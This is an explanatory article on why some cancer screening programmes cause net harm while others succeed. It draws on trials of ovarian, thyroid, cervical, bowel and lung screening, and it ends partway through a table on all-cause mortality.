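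The government is paying the Sheffield team to keep the model up to date for three more years. The UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) says important findings from TRANSFORM will go into the model, along with suitable evidence on newer blood tests. TRANSFORM's first results may arrive within two or three years, but they will show which cancers each method finds. The ERSPC investigators first reported a reduction in deaths after nine years of follow-up, so TRANSFORM is unlikely to show before the mid-2030s whether the new methods save lives.

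## Where does the harm of an imperfect test come from?

A PSA test is only a blood test. The incontinence and impotence that made it so controversial come from treatment, sometimes years later. Ovarian, thyroid and neuroblastoma screening largely fit the same pattern, with most of the serious physical harm coming from what is done after a result rather than from the test. But some harms need no follow-up, and the test's accuracy still determines how many people are exposed to the harms that do.

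### Why a cascade is hard to stop

*The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (Mold and Stein, 1986) is an early account of the problem. *Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) draws on it to define a cascade as a seemingly unstoppable succession of medical services, often set off by an unnecessary test or an unexpected result. In one of its examples, a healthy man of 30 has a yearly check-up, and his doctor hears a heart murmur that is probably harmless and orders an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan suggests high blood pressure in the lungs, so the man sees a cardiologist and then goes into hospital, where doctors pass a tube into his heart and find that the pressure is normal. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but the man would have been better off if his doctor had not listened to his heart.

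Once a doctor has seen an abnormality, doing nothing about it becomes a decision that may turn out badly. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American doctors about their most recent cascade. Of those who investigated further, 59% thought the finding looked medically important, 44% were following the usual practice around them, and 31% were worried about being sued. IPM Newsroom reports in *How a clinician’s desire to be thorough can cause a harmful spiral* that 41% of doctors in the same survey said they had continued a cascade even though they believed the next test was medically unimportant.

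Each new test can also turn up an incidental finding, which is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the test. By some estimates, up to 52% of scans and laboratory tests produce one. Suppose a set of blood tests measures 20 unrelated quantities, and each result is normal for 95% of healthy people. The share of healthy people with 20 normal results is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. The other 64% have at least one abnormal result for a doctor to explain.

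### How often do tests set off cascades?

Almost all the doctors in the survey (99.4%) had seen a cascade, 77% had seen one lead to an invasive test on one of their patients, and 51% had seen one lead to a hospital stay. Most (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients. They mentioned psychological harm most often (68%), and 16% mentioned physical harm. Most of the doctors (91%) had also seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable, but 31% saw fruitless cascades at least once a month, compared with 15% who saw useful ones that often.

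These percentages are shares of doctors, so they don't show how often a test leads to a cascade. A doctor who orders thousands of tests will see a cascade sooner or later, even if cascades are rare. Insurance records give a better idea of the rate. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,275 healthy people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who had a yearly check-up. It compared those who had a routine test with those who didn't. In the next 90 days, an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, led to about six extra events per 100 people, such as scans, procedures and appointments. A urine test led to about five, and a thyroid hormone test led to none.

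So most routine tests lead to no further care. The extra care after an electrocardiogram cost about $10 per person, less than the $23 charged for the test. But according to Ganguli, the follow-up to an unnecessary electrocardiogram before cataract surgery cost ten times as much as the test. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* found that every dollar spent on PSA tests for men aged 70 and over led to another six dollars of follow-up care. The size of a cascade depends on what doctors usually do next, and after a suspicious ovarian scan they may have to operate.

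### Ovarian screening and needless surgery

*Recommendations and Choices for BRCA Mutation Carriers at Risk for Ovarian Cancer* explains that confirming a suspected ovarian cancer takes major surgery, because a needle biopsy could spill cancer cells into the abdomen. The review cites a target that at least 10% of positive screening results should be correct. Even that allows nine needless operations for every cancer found, and the disease is so rare that a test needs a specificity above 99% to meet the target.

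PLCO, the American trial that tested PSA screening, also offered women aged 55 to 74 an ultrasound scan and a blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. After about 12 years, 118 women in the screening group and 100 in the comparison group had died of ovarian cancer, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the women who had surgery because of a false positive, 15% had a serious complication. *Ovarian cancer screening*, a review of the trials, notes that the women's own doctors handled positive results without a set protocol.

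A much larger British trial, UKCTOCS, controlled the follow-up centrally. It randomly assigned 202,638 women past the menopause to one of three groups. Half had no screening, a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan, and a quarter had a yearly CA125 test. A computer program compared each CA125 result with the woman's earlier ones, and she had an ultrasound scan only if the level looked suspicious. *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures for surgery and complications, and *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) gives those for deaths.

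| | Blood test first | Ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50,624 | 50,623 | 101,299 |
| Yearly screens | 345,570 | 327,775 | – |
| Cancers found by screening | 212 | 164 | – |
| Women without cancer who had surgery after a positive result | 488 | 1,634 | – |
| Complications of that surgery | 15 | 57 | – |
| Women with complications from the tests | 30 | 61 | – |
| Died of ovarian cancer within about 16 years | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.61% |

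The tests caused more complications than the needless surgery did, but this is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears, because there were hundreds of times as many tests as operations. In the blood-test group, about one screen in 11,500 led to a complication, compared with one operation in 33. The count of complications also leaves out the harm of the operation itself, which 2,122 women without cancer went through.

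The trial suggests that the operations that followed false positives were in addition to those women would have had anyway for other reasons. Outside the screening programme, a similar share of women in all three groups, 0.8 to 0.9%, had their ovaries removed and turned out not to have cancer.

Early results, after 11 years, showed 15% fewer ovarian cancer deaths in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group. The difference could have been due to chance, but it seemed to be growing. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* estimated that the harms of false positives and earlier treatment outweighed the benefit over those 11 years, but that screening might be good value over a lifetime if the benefit lasted.

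After 16 years, the difference had shrunk to 4%, with a margin of error from a 17% reduction to a 10% increase. Yet screening with the blood test had led to 47% more diagnoses at stage I, the earliest, and 25% fewer at stage IV, the most advanced. Menon and colleagues think the cancers it caught earlier were probably too aggressive for the available treatment to cure, even at an early stage.

By the usual standards, the blood-test strategy was very accurate. If only results that led to surgery count as positive, it cleared more than 99.8% of women without cancer at each screen, and 30% of the women it sent for surgery had cancer, three times the target. It still did net harm, because the 488 needless operations came with no measurable reduction in deaths. Accuracy did affect the amount of harm, since the less accurate ultrasound strategy sent more than three times as many women without cancer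 for surgery.

### Thyroid screening in South Korea

False positives caused most of the harm in ovarian screening, but thyroid screening in South Korea harmed people who did have cancer. The national cancer screening programme that the government launched in 1999 did not include the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound machines were spreading, and many healthy people had their necks scanned too. In *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2017) report that new diagnoses rose from 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 71.3 in 2013. They also found that districts had about 11% more diagnoses for every 100 extra needle biopsies per 100,000 residents.

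Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, traced what happened to the patients. Their rates are higher than Cho's partly because they counted only adults.

| | 2006 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses per 100,000 adults | 46.6 | 115.0 | 63.5 |
| New diagnoses | 15,943 | 44,174 | 25,165 |
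| People with lasting complications of surgery | 3,043 | 6,937 | 4,294 |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer | 322 | 358 | 331 |

About 93% of the patients had surgery. The table includes two complications, vocal cord paralysis and damage to the parathyroid glands (which control the body's calcium), and only in patients who needed care for them more than a month after the operation. In 2013, the peak year, 7,694 people had one of these complications, about 20 times the number who died of thyroid cancer. Most patients also needed thyroid hormone tablets. An ultrasound scan of the neck carries almost no physical risk, so nearly all of this harm came from the cascade.

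Income patterns make it unlikely that a real epidemic caused the rise in diagnoses. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85. The richest were also about twice as likely to have been screened, yet the poorest had the highest death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which are much harder to overdiagnose, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2026) argues that obesity, pollution and other causes explain part of the worldwide rise in thyroid cancer, because large and advanced tumours have become more common too, but it still regards overdiagnosis as the main cause. None of the other causes could plausibly multiply a country's diagnosis rate by ten in 13 years and then nearly halve it in three.

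Screening may have prevented a few deaths. The death rate fell from about 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–10 to 0.8 in 2011–15. If screening caused the whole fall, it prevented roughly 75 deaths a year, while several thousand people a year were left with lasting complications. It probably prevented far fewer deaths than that. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) shows that deaths had been falling since 2002 among men and 2004 among women, before most of the rise in diagnoses.

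People often credit the reversal to a group of Korean doctors who publicly objected to thyroid screening in 2014. Oh and colleagues point out that diagnoses had peaked in 2012, and suggest that the decline started with the Korean Thyroid Association's 2010 guidelines, which advised doctors to limit needle biopsies of thyroid lumps. But the rate of diagnosis fell by only 4% in 2013, then by 26% in 2014 and 22% in 2015, so the public objections probably did more than the guidelines.

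### Did Korean doctors cut back too far?

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) covers 434,228 patients. Each year, thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 of the patients diagnosed in 2013, but 2.70 per 1,000 of those diagnosed in 2018.

Studies that divide thyroid cancer deaths by Korea's whole population found a steady decline into the late 2010s. Kim and colleagues instead divided the deaths by the number of patients and the time each was followed, and there were far fewer patients after 2013. Just as overdiagnosis inflates survival rates, a fall in overdiagnosis raises the death rate among patients even when no more people die.

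The drop in diagnoses can't explain the whole increase in the death rate among patients. Between 2012 and 2015 the rate of diagnosis fell by 45%, enough to multiply the death rate by about 1.8 if all the missing cancers were harmless, but the death rate rose to more than three times its 2013 level. Shorter follow-up may account for some of the rest, because patients with very advanced cancer die soon after diagnosis and the researchers could follow the 2018 patients for two years at most. They also compared deaths within a year of diagnosis, which largely avoids this problem. On that measure, patients diagnosed in 2015–18 did about as badly as those diagnosed in 2005–11, and only those diagnosed in the peak years of 2012–14 did better. We would expect this if harmless cancers had lowered the death rate in the peak years.

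Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors are now missing some dangerous cancers until it is too late, but they could not check this because their database had no information on how advanced each cancer was. Delayed diagnoses might also take years to affect the national death rate. The figures are a reason to keep monitoring, but they are not evidence that the mass scanning saved lives.

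### Neuroblastoma screening in Japan

Japan's abandoned programme to screen infants for neuroblastoma is an even clearer case. The test needed only a urine sample, and the serious harm came from treating tumours that might have disappeared on their own. These children needed either a way to tell which tumours were dangerous or doctors willing to wait before treating. A more accurate test for neuroblastoma would not have protected them, because the diagnosis was already right.

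### Harms that need no cascade

Unlike a cascade, false reassurance does harm through a lack of follow-up. In the British ovarian trial, doctors diagnosed 237 ovarian cancers in the blood-test group within a year of a screen, and screening had missed 38 of them. The trial can't show how many of those women ignored a symptom because their screen had come back clean. Any such harm was too small to raise the death rate above that of the unscreened women, but it could have cancelled out a small benefit.

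Anxiety is harder to classify because a worrying letter can upset someone before any follow-up begins, and a long series of further tests prolongs the worry. Normal results make up for less of this than one might expect. *‘I’m fishing really’*, a study of blood tests in general practice, cites research showing that normal results do little to reassure patients, and found that borderline results may make them more anxious.

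Radiation and discomfort come from the test itself. They are usually slight, but everyone tested bears them, so they can offset a small benefit. The claim that harm comes from the follow-up is therefore strongest for blood tests, urine tests and ultrasound scans, and weaker when the test is invasive, like a colonoscopy, or when the follow-up is mild.

### How can doctors interrupt a cascade?

One way to reduce this harm is to require a stronger finding before acting, as the Korean guidelines did for biopsies. A stricter threshold spares many people an investigation, but it also misses or delays some diagnoses that matter. Doctors often have to set the threshold themselves. In the American survey, 53% knew of no guideline for the finding that had started their latest cascade, and two thirds wanted laboratory and scan reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next.

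Repeating the test before doing anything invasive can remove most false positives. The test in the earlier example wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 healthy people and correctly flagged 90 of 100 ill ones. If everyone who tested positive is tested again, and the test's errors are random, about 25 healthy people and 81 ill people test positive twice. The positive predictive value rises from 15% to 77%, but the second test misses nine of the ill people the first one caught. Repetition works less well when the error has a lasting cause, such as a harmless ovarian cyst that may still be there at the next scan.

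Waiting for another test can also delay diagnosis. Menon and colleagues think their trial could have shortened the time from abnormal screen to diagnosis, and that doctors could have acted sooner when CA125 was rising but the scan looked normal. But repeating a test has little downside when the result is probably a laboratory error. *When Numbers Lie* describes a patient whose falsely low red blood cell reading led to a transfusion and an urgent camera examination of the stomach. It recommends that laboratories automatically repeat an alarming result that does not fit the patient's condition.

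Doctors can also watch a small abnormality instead of removing it, as they now do for many prostate cancers. In Korea, the share of thyroid cancer patients who had no thyroid surgery rose from 8% in 2012 to 15% in 2018, and by 2018 more than half of the operations left part of the gland in place. Watching avoids or delays surgery, but the patient still lives with a cancer diagnosis and years of appointments. Watching also depends on patients coming back, because a few small thyroid cancers do grow quickly.

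The surest way to prevent a cascade is not to test. Ganguli observes that it is harder to "unsee" an incidental finding than to avoid seeing it. Welch, the co-author of *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, told Time magazine, "Once you've committed to testing, it makes sense to commit to everything else." On this view, people should think about a possible biopsy or operation when they are invited for screening rather than when they get the result. Korean experts now advise against routine thyroid scans for healthy people. Not testing also means giving up any benefit of early treatment. That loss is small for neuroblastoma or ovarian cancer, where the studies found no reduction in deaths, but many more people would die of diseases for which early treatment works.

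## Why did cervical, colorectal and lung screening succeed with imperfect tests?

An Indian trial of cervical screening and the main American trial of lung scans both found that screening reduced deaths, even though few positive results turned out to be serious disease. In the Indian trial, only 11% of the women who tested positive for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a serious precancerous lesion. In the American trial, fewer than 4% of positive results were cancer. Even the PSA test, at 9 to 33%, compares well with these figures. The British ovarian trial had a higher figure than either, since 30% of the women sent for surgery under its blood-test strategy had cancer, but screening did not measurably reduce deaths.

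### How can a test that misses half the lesions prevent cancer?

For a smear test, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory looks for abnormal ones. The aim is to find precancerous lesions, which pathologists grade from CIN1, the mildest, to CIN3. *Overview of the European and North American studies on HPV testing* (2006) pooled data on more than 60,000 women and found that a single smear detected only 53% of lesions graded CIN2 or worse and correctly cleared 96.3% of women without such lesions.

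A missed cervical lesion usually does no harm for years. Some of the best evidence comes from an unethical study at a hospital in Auckland, where doctors withheld treatment from many women with CIN3 between 1965 and 1974. *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer* (2008) found that 31% of 143 women who had only had a biopsy developed cancer within 30 years, compared with 0.7% of 593 women who had adequate treatment. CIN3 is therefore dangerous, but it progresses slowly enough that a woman whose first smear misses it will probably have several more chances to have it detected.

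Day and Moss (1986), in *Screening for squamous cervical cancer*, measured the value of those chances using records from eight countries. In British Columbia, the cancer rate in the two years after one clear smear was about 40% of the rate in unscreened women, which implies that a single smear missed about 40% of the lesions that would become cancer. If a second smear's errors are independent of the first's, both will miss 16% of these lesions (0.4 × 0.4). The cancer rate among women with repeated clear smears was close to 16% of the unscreened rate. The table gives their estimates for women who have had at least one earlier smear and attend every screening from age 35 to 64.

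| Years between smears | Number of smears | Reduction in cervical cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 64.1% |
| 5 | 6 | 83.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 90.8% |
| 2 | 15 | 92.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 93.5% |

Three smears prevent nearly two thirds of cases, while 30 prevent hardly more than ten do. Day and Moss also point out that testing every woman once a decade is far better than testing 30% of women every three years. Both plans use the same number of smears, but the second cannot help the 70% of women who are never tested.

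Repeated screening also adds false alarms, unlike retesting only the people who tested positive. If a smear wrongly flags 3.7% of healthy women each time, and the errors are independent, 31% of healthy women will have at least one false alarm in ten rounds. Repeated screening is therefore a good remedy for low sensitivity only when a false alarm does little harm.

### Did cervical cancer become rarer?

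Smears came into wide use before doctors expected randomised trials, so no trial has compared them with no screening in the countries that adopted them first. The main evidence comes from national cancer rates. Nygård (2011) reports in *Screening for cervical cancer* that Finland and Norway both had about 15 cases per 100,000 women a year in the 1960s. Finland began inviting women for regular smears early in that decade, and by the 1990s its rate was below 4. Norway left smears to individual women and their doctors until 1995, and its rate was still 13. After Norway organised a programme, the rate fell to 9.

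Other differences between the countries could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Hemminki, Kanerva and colleagues (2022), in *Cervical, vaginal and vulvar cancer incidence and survival trends*, found that cervical cancer rates in Denmark and Finland levelled off at 25 to 30% of their peak. Rates of vaginal and vulvar cancer, which the same virus can cause but nobody screened for, stayed at about 2 per 100,000. A general decline in infection should have reduced those cancers too. Overdiagnosis cannot explain the fall in cervical cancer either, because it adds cases.

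Attendance also matters. Hemminki and colleagues put participation at 93% in Finland and about 70% in Norway. Nygård reports that about half of Norwegian cases occur in the 20% of women who do not attend, which makes their risk about four times that of women who do. Some of that difference may be due to other risks more common among women who do not attend.

The success of cervical screening has limits. Snellman, Pankakoski and colleagues found in *Increased cervical cancer incidence in the target age of screening* (2026) that the Finnish rate of cervical cancer had risen by about 1.7% a year since 2008, both among women who attended screening and among those who did not. They attribute the rise partly to changing risk factors and partly to a more sensitive test that finds more existing cancers.

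### The Indian trial

That newer test looks for human papillomavirus (HPV), the sexually transmitted infection that causes nearly all cervical cancer. It detects 96% of lesions graded CIN2 or worse, but only 91% of women without such lesions test negative, because most infections never lead to cancer. *HPV screening for cervical cancer in rural India* (Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in 131,746 women aged 30 to 59, almost none of whom had been screened for cervical cancer before. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clusters of villages to one HPV test, one smear, one inspection of the cervix after applying dilute acetic acid, or usual care. The table shows the results after eight years.

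| | HPV test | Smear | Inspection | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34,126 | 32,058 | 34,074 | 31,488 |
| Positive results that were CIN2 or CIN3 | 11.3% | 19.3% | 7.4% | – |
| Later cancers per 100,000 women a year after a negative result | 3.7 | 15.5 | 16.0 | – |
| Deaths from cervical cancer | 34 | 54 | 56 | 64 |
| Deaths per 1,000 women | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Only the HPV test reduced deaths by more than chance could easily explain. Its positive results were less reliable than the smear's, but its negative results were more reliable. Sensitivity matters much more in a programme with one round than in one with ten, because later rounds can catch what earlier ones missed. This may not fully explain the HPV test's advantage, because slightly more CIN2 and CIN3 lesions were detected in the smear group than in the HPV group (262 against 245).

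Treatment also mattered. A separate trial in southern India found 35% fewer deaths with the same kind of visual inspection that failed here, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suspect a higher rate of treatment was the reason.

### How much unnecessary treatment remains?

Cervical screening still leads to treatment for many women who would never have had cancer. Raffle, Alden and colleagues (2003), in *Outcomes of screening to prevent cancer*, analysed the records of 348,419 women in Bristol. They estimated that 1,000 women must be screened for 35 years to prevent one death. More than 150 of those women have an abnormal result, and more than 50 are treated. At least 80% of the high-grade lesions would not have become cancer.

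That is a lower risk than the Auckland women faced, mainly because Raffle and colleagues counted CIN2 as well as CIN3. *Clinical course of untreated cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 2 under active surveillance* (Tainio, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies and found that half of untreated CIN2 lesions regressed within two years, while 18% progressed to CIN3 or worse.

The number of treatments per death prevented also depends on how many women would have died without screening. Raffle and colleagues cite an estimate that screening was preventing 1,300 deaths a year in England and Wales by the late 1990s. Cancer Research UK's *cervical screening has saved 100000 lives* (2004) reports that the epidemiologist Julian Peto expected screening to prevent about 5,000 deaths a year in Britain in future. His forecast is higher because changes in sexual behaviour since the 1960s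 had made HPV much more common. If he was right, the Bristol figures understate the programme's efficiency for younger generations.

Treatment usually means removing a small piece of the cervix, often with a heated wire loop under local anaesthetic. This is a far smaller operation than removing an ovary or a prostate, but it can lead to premature birth in later pregnancies. The review *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+* cites pooled studies in which 10.7% of treated women gave birth prematurely, compared with 5.4% of untreated women. The risk was highest after the deepest excisions. *How many preterm births in England are due to excision* attributes about 840 premature births a year in England to the treatment.

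*Preterm Birth Following Active Surveillance vs Loop Excision*, a study of 10,537 women, found that premature births were no less common when doctors watched CIN2 instead of removing it. Women who had the operation after a period of watching had a higher risk than those who had it immediately. The women were not randomly assigned, so the comparison may be misleading, but it weakens the case for watching CIN2 to protect pregnancies.

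### Finding polyps in the bowel

Most bowel cancers grow over many years from polyps, small growths on the bowel lining. A doctor who finds one during a colonoscopy can usually remove it straight away with a wire loop. Many polyps would never have become cancer, so overtreatment happens here too, but removing one adds little to an examination the patient is already having.

The oldest bowel cancer screening test looks for traces of blood in the stool. Blood is a crude sign, because tumours do not bleed all the time and piles also bleed. Even so, trials of the original chemical test found 12% fewer deaths from bowel cancer, according to Toes‐Zoutendijk, Arbyn and colleagues (2026) in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, a review behind Europe's official advice on cancer prevention. They recommend a newer, more sensitive version every two years from age 50 to 74. This version measures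 the amount of blood, so each country can choose a cut-off that suits the number of colonoscopies its hospitals can do.

Only people with a positive stool test go on to colonoscopy, which causes 3 to 7 deaths per 100,000 examinations. The stool test has to be repeated because a polyp or tumour that was not bleeding in one round may be bleeding in the next.

Doctors can also look for polyps directly, without waiting for them to bleed. In flexible sigmoidoscopy, they use a shorter tube than in colonoscopy and examine only the lower bowel. Trials of a single sigmoidoscopy found 24% fewer cases of bowel cancer and 25% fewer deaths from it. As with cervical screening, the fall in new cases is evidence that removing precursors prevents cancer.

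### Does the colonoscopy trial undo this success?

Colonoscopy examines the whole bowel. Observational studies led many specialists to believe that it cut both colorectal cancer cases and deaths by at least half. NordICC is the first randomised trial to compare it with no screening. Its researchers invited a third of 84,583 people aged 55 to 64 in Norway, Poland and Sweden to have one colonoscopy. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (2026) reports the results after 13 years.

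| | Invited | Not invited | Relative reduction (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28,217 | 56,366 | – |
| Developed bowel cancer | 1.46% | 1.80% | 19% (10 to 29%) |
| Died of bowel cancer | 0.41% | 0.47% | 12% (32% reduction to 8% increase) |

The researchers had to invite 294 people to screening to prevent one cancer, down from 455 at the ten-year follow-up. The difference in deaths could be due to chance.

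*Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, states that only 42% of the invited people had the colonoscopy, ranging from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway. The researchers estimate that if everyone had attended, new cases would have fallen by 45%, which is close to what specialists had expected. They estimate that deaths would have fallen by 30%, with a margin of error from a 74% reduction to a 25% increase. This is less encouraging than the 50% reduction in deaths suggested by a ten-year analysis of the people who attended.

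Low mortality in the comparison group made a benefit harder to detect. The researchers who planned the trial expected 0.82% of that group to die of bowel cancer, but only 0.47% did. The number of new cases was close to their forecast, so better treatment probably explains the lower death rate. A 25% reduction, like the one in the sigmoidoscopy trials, would have prevented about two deaths per 1,000 people at the expected rate but only 1.2 at the actual rate.

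NordICC therefore doesn't contradict the sigmoidoscopy trials, whose result lies within its margin of error. *Contrasts in colorectal cancer incidence and mortality in screening trials* (Meester, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared NordICC's ten-year results with those of four sigmoidoscopy trials. At ten years, two of the four had also found clearly fewer cancers but no clear reduction in deaths. However, only NordICC had more bowel cancer deaths in the invited group than in the control group during the first seven years. Nobody has explained that difference, so low attendance and better treatment may not fully explain the disappointing result.

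The trial does weaken the claim that inviting people for one colonoscopy saves many lives. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, inviting 1,000 people would have prevented about 1.5 deaths over 13 years. The gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat told AGA that the trial was too small to settle the effect on deaths and needed longer follow-up. Oslo University Hospital's *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in the The Lancet* is more doubtful that a benefit will appear later, but argues that preventing cancer may justify screening even if it prevents no deaths.

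That argument is reasonable for colonoscopy. Someone who avoids bowel cancer also avoids major surgery and perhaps chemotherapy, which is a benefit in itself. The harms were also small. *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022) reports 15 cases of major bleeding among 11,843 people examined, with no perforated bowels and no deaths from screening. The same argument would not justify ovarian or thyroid screening, which did not make cancer rarer.

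### Lung scans and heavy smokers

Lung screening does not find a precursor that doctors can remove, and screening with chest X-rays had already failed in the Mayo Lung Project. A low-dose CT scan, which builds a detailed picture of the lungs from many X-ray images, can show much smaller tumours than a chest X-ray can.

The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) enrolled 53,454 Americans aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a packet a day for at least 30 years, and who either still smoked or had stopped within the past 15. Half were offered a yearly CT scan for three years, and the other half a yearly chest X-ray. The CT scans produced 18,146 positive results, of which 17,497 were false alarms. Yet in the results published in 2011, 356 people in the CT group had died of lung cancer, compared with 443 in the X-ray group, a reduction of 20%.

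That is about 200 false alarms for every death prevented. If each person saved gains ten years of life, as in the earlier worked example, each false alarm would have to be as bad as losing 18 days of life for the false alarms alone to cancel the benefit. Most false alarms led only to further scans, and fewer than one in 1,000 led to a major complication.

The balance would be much worse if the trial had enrolled people of the same age regardless of how much they smoked. Lung cancer killed about 309 people per 100,000 a year in the X-ray group, and CT screening lowered that by about 62. Among people with a tenth of that risk, the same 20% reduction would prevent only about six deaths. If their scans showed harmless nodules just as often, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for each death prevented instead of 200. The same scanner has a higher predictive value among heavy smokers because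 more of them have lung cancer.

Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues pooled eight trials with 91,122 participants and found 21% fewer lung cancer deaths, so the evidence of benefit does not come from NLST alone. They recommend scans only for people aged 50 to 80 who are at increased risk, as judged by age and smoking history or by a tested risk model.

### Rules for small nodules

Most false alarms in NLST came from nodules, small spots on the lung that are usually scars or other harmless tissue. A needle biopsy of every one would injure many healthy people. The Dutch-Belgian trial NELSON used a stricter set of rules, based on each nodule's volume as measured by computer:

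- Below 50 cubic millimetres, or about 5 millimetres across, the result was negative.
- Above 500 cubic millimetres, or about 10 millimetres across, it was positive.
- In between, the person had another scan about three months later. The result became positive only if the nodule was growing fast enough to double in volume within 400 days.

These rules use growth over time as a second test. Dangerous tumours usually grow and scars do not, so a repeat scan after three months can distinguish many of them without a needle biopsy. Only about 2% of NELSON's scans ended in a positive result, and about 44% of those positives were cancer, compared with less than 4% of positives in NLST. Among the 13,195 men in the main analysis, the group offered four scans over five and a half years had 24% fewer lung cancer deaths after ten years than the group offered none.

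Part of the improvement in predictive value comes from how the trials defined a positive result. NLST counted most nodules as positive from the start, whereas NELSON waited for the second scan. About 9% of NELSON's screened participants had at least one of these extra scans, and they may have worried for three months even though the trial did not record a false positive. But they were spared unnecessary investigations, and deaths still fell.

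Overdiagnosis is harder to rule out. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that CT screening increases the number of lung cancers diagnosed by 5% compared with no screening, with a margin of error from a 12% reduction to a 25% increase. An overdiagnosed patient may lose part of a lung, which is a greater harm than an unnecessary polyp removal. Unlike ovarian screening, though, lung screening reduced both deaths and advanced cancers, the latter by 25%.

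### What the disputed programmes lacked

Much of the success of cervical and bowel screening comes from removing precursors before they can become cancer, and much of the success of lung screening comes from screening only people at high risk. In all three programmes, acting early prevents serious disease or death, and doctors can check a positive result without major surgery. Relatively few people get major treatment for something harmless, because cervical and bowel treatments are mostly minor and lung screening seems to overdiagnose few people.

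In ovarian screening, early treatment did not measurably reduce deaths, and only an operation could confirm a positive result. Thyroid and neuroblastoma screening also showed little or no sign of preventing deaths, and led to major treatment for many harmless tumours.

PSA screening prevents some deaths, and prostate cancer grows slowly enough for repeated tests. The weakness of PSA screening was that it led many men to have surgery or radiotherapy for harmless cancers. MRI and active surveillance now make such treatment less common.

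Breast screening comes closest to the successful programmes. It probably prevents deaths, and further X-rays or a needle biopsy can settle most false alarms. But it still leads to major surgery for some harmless cancers. Mammograms also find DCIS, a possible precursor, but removing it has not visibly reduced invasive breast cancer the way removing CIN3 reduced cervical cancer. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues nevertheless recommend mammography alongside the three successful programmes, but consider it too early to recommend prostate screening.

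## Should screening be judged by deaths from the disease or by all deaths?

Researchers who tested cervical, bowel and lung screening counted deaths from the cancer they were looking for, known as disease-specific mortality. Some doctors think screening should instead be judged by whether it reduces all-cause mortality, which counts deaths from any cause. That total includes deaths caused by follow-up, and a man who avoids dying of bowel cancer but dies in the same month from complications of surgery has gained nothing. Using all-cause mortality also means that nobody has to decide what each person died of.

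### When the recorded cause of death is wrong

Screening can affect the cause of death a doctor writes on a death certificate. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Research Examines the Value of Cancer Screening* (2002) describes two such errors, studied by William Black, David Haggstrom and Gilbert Welch. In slippery linkage, follow-up after screening causes a death that the doctor attributes to something else. For example, an invasive test may cause a fatal heart attack that the doctor records as heart disease. This makes screening look better than it is. In sticky diagnosis, the doctor attributes a death to cancer because the cancer is already in the patient's notes, although the patient died of something else. Screened people have more cancer diagnoses, so this error makes screening look worse than it is.

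Suppose a trial has 100,000 people in each group, and doctors record 350 cancer deaths among the unscreened and 280 among the screened. Screening seems to have saved 70 lives. If another 30 screened people died of complications that doctors recorded as heart disease, it actually saved 40. If doctors instead wrongly attributed 30 of the 280 deaths to cancer, screening prevented 100 cancer deaths.

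Investigators can reduce these errors by asking independent experts to read each person's medical notes without knowing which group the person was in. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, a paper on the British CAP trial of PSA testing, points out that errors equally common in both groups would at worst make the effect of screening look modestly smaller. But the experts may still fail to connect a death with treatment the patient had years earlier.

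Black and his colleagues compared deaths from the disease with all deaths in 12 trials of breast, bowel and lung cancer screening. In five of the trials, screening looked beneficial on one measure but not on the other. They attributed this to misrecorded causes of death, and thought the problem was mainly "slippery linkage", in which deaths caused by screening or the treatment that follows it are recorded as deaths from something else.

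### Do screened people live longer?

*Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2023) judged six common tests by deaths from all causes, using 18 long-term trials with 2.1 million participants. The table gives most of the results, with margins of error in brackets. Risk ratios below 1 favour screening.

| Test | Years of follow-up | Risk ratio for all deaths | Estimated days of life gained |
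|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy | 15 | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.00) | 110 (0 to 274) |
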